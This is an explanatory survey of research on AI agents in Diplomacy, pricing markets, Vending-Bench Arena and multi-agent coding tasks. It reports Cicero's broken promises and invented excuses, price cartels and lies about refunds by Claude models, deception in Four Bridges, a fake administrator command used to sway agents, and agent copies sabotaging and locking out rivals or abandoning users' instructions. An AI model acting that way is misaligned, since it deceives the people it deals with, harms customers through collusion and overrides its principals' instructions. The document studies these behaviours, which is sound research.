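A player wins outright by controlling 18 centres, which two allies can't both do. If nobody does, a common scoring system divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's centres. Two allies with 17 centres each would get half the points each, but one who took a single centre from the other would get everything. Betrayal can also raise a player's score much earlier in the game. If three surviving players have 12, 12 and 10 centres, the first gets 37% of the points, and taking two centres from the second raises that to 49%. Not every alliance ends in betrayal. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of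 No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that experienced players often agree to a draw after working together to stop a leader.

### Diplodocus and human conventions

That paper introduced Diplodocus, a Meta AI agent for a version of the game without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned entirely from self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game with human-like players. When players need to cooperate, agents trained by self-play may settle on conventions that only their copies share. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to language, since agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

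They therefore trained a network to imitate human games, then penalised self-play for straying too far from it. Each player maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where u is the expected score of policy π, τ is the imitated human policy, and the second term measures how far π departs from τ. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the calculation proceeds, the player chooses action a with a probability proportional to

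$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value. Suppose people make a certain move only a hundredth as often as the usual one, but it is worth 0.02 more on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. At λ = 0.1, the player makes the unusual move about once for every 80 times it makes the usual one. At λ = 0.001, it makes the unusual move practically every time.

During play, Diplodocus assumed that all players, itself included, had values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own moves using the lowest value. It could therefore expect fairly human behaviour from others while departing from human habits when that was to its advantage.

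Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games that each had one agent and six people. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table shows average scores, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, and ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
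|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a looser constraint | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. But DORA's score fits the argument that self-play alone is not enough. Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

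Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later agent Cicero, had a worse experience. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together. When he began cooperating and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

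This is one player's memory of one game, so it doesn't show how often Diplodocus betrayed its allies. The needless support fits the functional definition of manipulation, because it could help Diplodocus only through Zijlstra's response. But it may not have been part of a plan to betray him. Diplodocus looked one turn ahead, used a trained network to judge the resulting positions and recalculated its policy every turn. It may have favored peace with Austria while Austria was well defended, and an attack once it wasn't. Comparing how often such support came before an attack and how often it came before lasting cooperation would give better evidence than a single game.

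Diplodocus also took risks that relied on other players not attacking it. As Germany, it often built mainly fleets, which left its western border weak against France. Zijlstra recalls that most French players didn't attack, because they saw a naval Germany as no threat.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero plays the full game, with negotiation in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it combines planning with a language model. It prepares a message in four steps:

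1. **Plan its own orders.** Cicero predicts what each player will do from the board, their conversations with it and what they stand to gain. It then chooses the orders it expects to work best.
2. **Choose what to ask for.** From the orders the recipient might plausibly give, it picks those that would help Cicero most.
3. **Write the message.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes text that fits both sets of orders. It learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games.
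4. **Filter the result.** Several checks remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. It commits to a single set of orders so that its words and actions match, even though some randomness would make it harder to predict.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero filters its messages for strategic value. Cicero generates eight candidate messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates how well its planned orders would do against that response. If the estimates differ enough, which the developers expected about 15% of the time, it discards the worst three messages and picks at random from the others. This filter selects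 messages for their effect on another player's behaviour, which is manipulation in the functional sense, although a truthful offer of help can also pass the filter.

Cicero entered 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that those games included an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

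### Silence before an attack, excuses afterwards

Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to attack an English army in Belgium. A message announcing the attack would help England defend, so the value filter is likely to remove it. A promise to leave Belgium alone would contradict the plan, so the consistency check is likely to remove that too. Cicero can still send a vague message or none.

Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero usually stopped messaging a player once it had settled on a plan that the player would dislike. He explained that its candidate messages were honest about the plan and that the value filter rejected them all. But a filter that removes three messages out of eight can't cause silence on its own, so other parts of the system must have contributed.

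The Diplomacy agent Cicero had a separate network, trained on when people send messages, that could stop it from messaging a player at all. The developers also added a rule that made Cicero try to send a message whenever its initial plan involved cooperating with the recipient, but they added no matching rule for planned attacks. Cicero tried to write to everyone each turn in the first two years of the game, but after that the rule favoured allies over targets. The language model also had difficulty expressing hostile plans, because people rarely announce an attack honestly.

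Silence can mislead an ally who takes it to mean that nothing has changed, but an agent that goes quiet only before attacking would soon become predictable. Cicero's silence was a less reliable sign of an attack, because Cicero sometimes also stopped replying when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero. Its opponents were also anonymous, so they had little chance to learn its habits over several games.

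After a move that an ally disliked, Cicero often opened the next discussion by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time and saying that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero repeated it to the same person, and many players kept cooperating. The consistency check couldn't easily catch it, because it compared messages with Cicero's planned orders, not with the reasons for its past behaviour.

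### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, said publicly that it would "never intentionally backstab". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched Cicero's game records and concluded that both claims were false. Their four main examples involve different parts of the system.

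In the most serious case, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the promise to England came after the plan with Germany. That order makes a simple change of mind unlikely. But the promise was about what Cicero would do if something happened later, and its plans for future turns came from a network that imitated people, not from its main planner. So although Cicero misled England, it may not have planned the deception in advance.

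In the second example, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of a region, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. Here the promise may have matched the plan when Cicero made it. The question is how strongly a promise held Cicero back once a better option appeared. When choosing its final orders, it maximised

$$u(a) + 0.003 \log \tau(a),$$

where u(a) is the expected score from orders a, and τ(a) is the probability that a person who had held the same conversations would give those orders. Suppose a promise makes attacking 100 times less likely than keeping the peace. The penalty for attacking is then 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would break the promise if doing so raised its expected share of the points by more than 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that it didn't model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest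 of the game. Its promises therefore restrained it only slightly, and nothing required it to warn an ally when its plan changed.

In the third example, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression pact, then explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The attack is good evidence that Cicero broke its word, but the explanation is weak evidence of why. Cicero's planner did consider what Russia might do, but the developers say that planned orders gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. The language model may have just written what a person would say in that position.

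In the last example, which is unrelated to strategy on the board, a technical fault kept Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false and may have helped it pass as human. But the developers knew that the language model tended to invent personal details, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", to reduce this. The reply looks more like an invention that the filters missed than a calculated lie.

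The model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from human dialogue that included lies. The developers removed only the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, and only when training the network that labelled each message with the orders it implied. They wanted the labels to reflect what a message claimed, even if its author did something else. During play, they could then give the message-writing model Cicero's real plan and get a message that usually matched it. Accounts of Cicero often overstate how honest its training data was. Park and colleagues write that the developers trained it on a "truthful" subset of games, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise reports that they excluded deceptive data.

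In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan. In another test, the consistency check caught 65% of only 20 contradictions.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* still classifies Cicero as functionally deceptive, because its definition depends on what a system leads others to accept, not on what its developers intended. This difference explains much of the disagreement. The developers mainly controlled whether Cicero's messages matched its orders for the current turn, and by that standard it is fair to call it "largely honest". Its partners also cared about later turns and about what it left out, where the system did much less to protect them. The claim that it would never intentionally backstab is harder to defend, since its planner could choose to attack an ally whenever the expected gain was large enough.

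Selected examples can't show how often Cicero broke its promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that AI players were present, played alongside copies of Cicero. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the orders that followed.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
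|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | – |

Cicero thus broke promises about half as often as people did with one another, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. Neither measure is very reliable. Only about half of the broken promises that the detection program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect silence or a false offer of a general alliance. The players correctly identified just five lies from other people.

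The same experiment suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics. It won 20 of the 24 games, but its attempts to change people's moves succeeded only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for attempts by other people. In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let only some copies send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

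### Language models without special training

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner or training on human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Players negotiated for three rounds before each set of orders, and games ended no later than the game year 1925. The score combined how long a model survived, how many centres it held and how early it won. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, while Mistral-Small scored 31.1.

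Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another checked whether the model kept them in its next set of orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
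| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Kimi-K2 made more promises to attack together, which all the models often broke, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini. These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76% because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise.

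Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence could also explain part of the pattern. Staying neutral often requires doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires a precise order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The judges agreed 84% of the time when Duffy and colleagues compared them on 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

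Keeping promises may also lower a player's score. o3 scored only 0.65 more than Kimi-K2 in games with negotiation, a difference that could easily be chance, but 3.1 more in games without messages. Other players regarded o3 much more favourably when they could negotiate, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies, though they didn't test this directly.

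In another experiment, every other player initially regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey shifted attitudes more than twice as far as the best ordinary approach. Because the researchers instructed the models to use these methods, the results show how easily the targets were misled, but not how often models choose to lie. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, and the experiment measured how they rated Turkey after one round of negotiation, but not whether they then left it undefended.

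The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how the models played. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with one that demanded constant attack. Results from one prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would treat its allies under another. *Democratizing Diplomacy* also measures mostly outcomes and broken promises, which leaves out much of how players persuade one another. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) addresses this by using a language model to label the tactics in individual messages, then comparing models with people and relating the tactics to success in the game.

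## Learned price collusion

Allies in Diplomacy gain at the expense of other players. When competing sellers cooperate to keep prices high, they gain at the expense of their customers, who usually aren't players in the game. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Several experiments suggest that learning programs can arrive at tacit collusion on their own.

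### A market with two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer similar products to 100 potential customers, and each unit costs 1 to make. If seller i charges the price p_i, it sells

$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}$$

units per round. The 1 in the denominator represents the customers' option of buying nothing. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Units sold |
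|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 84 |

The competitive price of 1.47 is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. One owner of both businesses would charge 1.92. Raising the price from 1.47 to 1.92 increases the sellers' combined profit by about 23. It reduces consumer surplus, the value buyers place on the product beyond what they pay, by about 39.

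If B charges 1.92, A does best by cutting its price to 1.66. B can then undercut A, and so on until both are back at 1.47. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can prevent this. If one price cut led both sellers to charge 1.47 forever, A would gain about 7 now and lose about 11 in every later round. Undercutting would then pay only if A's discount factor were below about 0.4.

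### Q-learners that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover such threats in essentially this market. Each seller was a separate Q-learner. It chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the joint-profit price, and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the last round. The sellers could not communicate and knew nothing about demand in advance. They chose at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

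Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where π is a seller's average profit, π_N its profit at the competitive price and π_M its profit at the joint-profit price. Competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and rate of experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain always fell between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85%, or about 32 points per round in the market above.

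Economists count high prices as collusion only when sellers reward high prices and punish low ones. To test for this, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round after training, then let both follow their learned strategies. The other seller cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices step by step, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

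For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3 to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round before recovering. This makes sense as punishment, but would not happen if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

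The sellers never learned grim trigger, a strategy that would have turned the first accidental price cut into a lasting price war. The strategies they had at the end of training could restart cooperation after such a cut.

Collusion weakened with more sellers but didn't disappear. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early laboratory studies rarely found tacit collusion among three human sellers and almost never among four, although some later studies did. The hardest test was a market that one seller entered and left at random, where the gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

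### Strategy or failure to learn?

Prices might also stay high because the programs never learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. Those learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and valued only immediate profit. Such learners can't punish a rival's past behavior or be deterred by future punishment, so their restricted output looks more like a mistake than a strategy.

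Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of check on their own sellers. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price list would explain. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price upwards. The gain rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which theory does not predict. The researchers suspect that a lower discount factor also disrupts learning.

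They also calculated each seller's best response to its trained rival. In about half the sessions, both sellers were already playing their best responses, and on average sellers gave up only 0.2% of their potential payoff. Profits were higher in settings with harsher punishments. Together with the results of the forced price cuts, this is good evidence that the final strategies were collusive.

It's less clear whether companies would ever get that far. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average. That would take two shops about 19 months if they changed their prices every minute, though prices start to rise much earlier. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, report that critics also consider such programs easy for competitors to exploit. A rival that knows how a Q-learner updates can steer it, and the best-response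 test covers only sellers that have finished learning. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that building into Q-learners the fact that customers buy less at higher prices could substantially change the outcome.

Evidence from real markets is suggestive but indirect. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon had automated their pricing. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others showing that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that better estimates what customers will pay. Fish and colleagues also count studies of German petrol stations and online sellers as support for the concern about collusion.

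Market data rarely show whether pricing software has learned to collude, because companies seldom reveal how their software works and high prices can have several causes. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need long training for this task, because they already have general knowledge about business. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each copy received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperation, or reveal the demand formula or that the competitor was a computer.

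The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the main goal. The second encouraged risky experiments and included the information that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and brought the sellers close to the maximum joint profit. The extra information in the second prompt can't explain the difference, because when the researchers asked models given the first prompt, they also answered that lower prices sell more.

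The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for the variants with published figures.

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with a preference for early profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 1.92 | 33.7 |

GPT-5.2 captured about 43% of the possible gain from collusion, less than GPT-4 with the same prompt. Telling GPT-4 to prefer early profits barely changed its prices, whereas lowering a Q-learner's discount factor greatly reduced collusion. The discount factor directly changes what a Q-learner maximises, but a language model has to interpret the instruction in its prompt. Notes written under the early-profit prompt were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the wording drew attention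 to the future.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether concerns about price wars in the sellers' written plans helped keep prices up. They went back to early rounds of finished games, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the seller set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes also erased the seller's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The written plans therefore had a modest effect on prices. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned price wars.

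The evidence that sellers actually punished price cuts is weaker than for the Q-learners. When a competitor's price fell by 0.10, a seller with the profit prompt cut its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and one with the undercutting prompt by about 0.002. Suppose a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round and its rival responded at the stronger of these rates. The cut would earn the seller about 7 points of profit, and the retaliation would cost it less than 3 in total. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than these averages. If it would not, the models may have been avoiding a price war even though their rivals would barely have retaliated.

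An aggressive seller could take advantage of a more cautious one. When Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt encouraged undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more.

Sellers can also collude by staying out of one another's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms selling several products came to specialise in different ones without communicating. In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi reports that this division lasted for hundreds of rounds and let the firms charge well above competitive prices.

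Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) extended the pricing experiments to groups of three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

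The agreements in the private channel are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are harder to interpret, because identical sellers in perfect competition would also charge the same price. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were or whether any agent punished a price cut. It also suggests that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which can eliminate competition. Copies of one model might then settle on the same high price without any threat of retaliation.

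### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives models a much longer business task in Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the models in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they all used human pseudonyms.

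While competing against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in the Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. Inc. reports that the model told one rival it was already coordinating with another. It also told a supplier that other distributors had offered much lower prices, but Andon Labs says it made up those offers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model also avoided paying refunds.

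Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The simulation put the models under pressure to win. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the tests in Anthropic's system cards (reports on new models), the Arena prompt for Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

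Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes part of the earlier misconduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but ran a worse business, with lower final balances in the single-player version.

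| | Maximum reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic likewise attributes the fall in profits to greater vulnerability to scams and weaker negotiation. Profits also fell because Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and, at maximum effort, wrote so much reasoning that it may have lost track of earlier events. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the change in conduct came from the training that Anthropic removed.

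Accounts of the improvement also differ. According to the system card, Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in earlier models, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it "disappeared". Andon Labs agrees about the lies over refunds and the pressure through supplies, but reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run, the model considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened price wars against competitors that broke their agreements.

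Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later model, Claude Fable 5, returning to deceptive negotiation and attempts to gain power over competitors. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

Sellers in Arena cartels also undercut each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the July 2026 round and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 made price agreements while secretly charging less, and broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average in the single-player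 version, though some reports named it the winner with that amount. Breaking a price agreement is dishonest towards the other sellers, but it gives customers a lower price.

The Arena is better evidence that models can organise a cartel than of how often they would do so for a real company. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, which may have made price-fixing seem harmless. When it declined to collude, it tended to mention the risk of punishment in its reasoning, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

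### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law was designed for agreements between people. Calvano and colleagues write that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so two programs that learn to respond to each other's public prices could escape it. Ghaemi adds that enforcement traditionally depends on evidence of intent, which is hard to prove when a company has only told its software to maximise profit. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that such a company may not know what strategy its software has learned.

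The agents in Vending-Bench Arena looked much more like an ordinary cartel, because they put their agreements in emails. But the owner of a real business whose agents did this might never have asked for an agreement or read the emails. Authorities have begun to reject ignorance as an excuse. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that blaming the model is not compliance, and that a company can't claim a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

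Asking a model whether it will collude is not a reliable check. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no and added that price-fixing was illegal. Yet GPT-4, the model that gave this answer, had kept prices high in their market without being told to collude. Neither of their main prompts asked for collusion, so a ban on prompts that do would not have covered them, although the choice between the two had a large effect on what customers paid.

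## Language-model agents in games and shared systems

Most language-model agents in games, including the GPT-4 sellers that kept prices high, were not trained in the game they play. The Gemma models that learned opponent shaping were an exception. A Q-learner's tactics come from the rewards it collected in the game, but a language model has many tactics available before the game starts. It may imitate text about how people or fictional machines behave in similar situations, or repeat kinds of moves that were rewarded during reinforcement learning on other tasks. The prompt may also supply the goal and much of the strategy.

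### Where a tactic comes from

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same prompt, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how developers built and trained them. It also changed a single sentence of the prompt to test whether the same model would behave differently. In the game, four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent and 0 for sharing it with more, and it loses a point for choosing the death room. One agent secretly learns which room is the death room, and nothing in the prompt tells it to deceive the others.

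Eight frontier models each played 49 games as the informed agent, the one player of four who knew which room was deadly. By the researchers' broad definition, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. When the researchers told all four players that one of them knew which room was deadly, the rate fell from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5.

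Researchers have to change a model's training to find out which part of it matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of imitated text by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that models learn behavior from text about AI, though the scores measured misalignment in general rather than tactics in games.

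The evidence about reinforcement learning is less direct. Anthropic found that business training contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty, but the model that followed differed in other ways too. Anthropic considered three explanations for why earlier Claude models misbehaved in tests of agents with conflicting goals: training that accidentally rewarded the behaviour, bad generalisation from other training, and gaps in safety training that let the models fall back on habits from their original training text. It now considers the gaps largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, most of the safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of agents using tools.

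Researchers can also test whether a model produces falsehoods because misleading someone is beneficial. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like a cover-up even though the two flips are independent. A better test compares denying a trade that happened, which protects the profit, with admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood is responding to the benefit of misleading someone. Even then, Shkolnikov argues, the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data.

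### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a Python program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine the copies shared, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

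Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another by shutting down rival programs, removing rivals' access and disguising their own software. The disguises are manipulation in the functional sense, because they helped only if a rival mistook the software for something else.

An episode could end with one agent locking out the others by force, all but one giving up, or all three accepting a truce, or it could remain unsettled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace had often worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than attacking them. Many then apologised in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

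The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some episodes one agent locked out the others before giving up its advantage and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that more skilled models can also use force faster. Still, an agent that cared only about finishing its own version would have had no reason to let its rivals back in, so something besides the assigned task must have influenced it. For example, an agent running on Mythos Preview worried that a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

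In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a contest over which language's version performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned that Rust would probably win and then proposed objective, verifiable criteria. It described the plan as "self-serving but genuinely principled". In one reasoning trace, it also warned against appearing to choose measures that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up control of the code.

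The result of such a contest could be biased even if every measurement were accurate, because the choice of what to measure strongly influences which agent wins. The other agents could see the criteria and could have asked for different ones, such as how easy the code would be to maintain. But the proposal worked only if they accepted it as fair, which makes it another case of functional manipulation. The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved. Asking a human to decide would have ended the conflict without that problem.

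### When copies act alike

All three agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another's position. But similarity can also do harm. In an Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to each other while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

A player gains by defecting only if its partner doesn't defect in the same round. If it knew that its partner would always make the same choice it did, it would do better to cooperate. Acting alike can also help players, as when Bertrand and colleagues' paired Q-learners escaped mutual defection by starting to cooperate in the same round.

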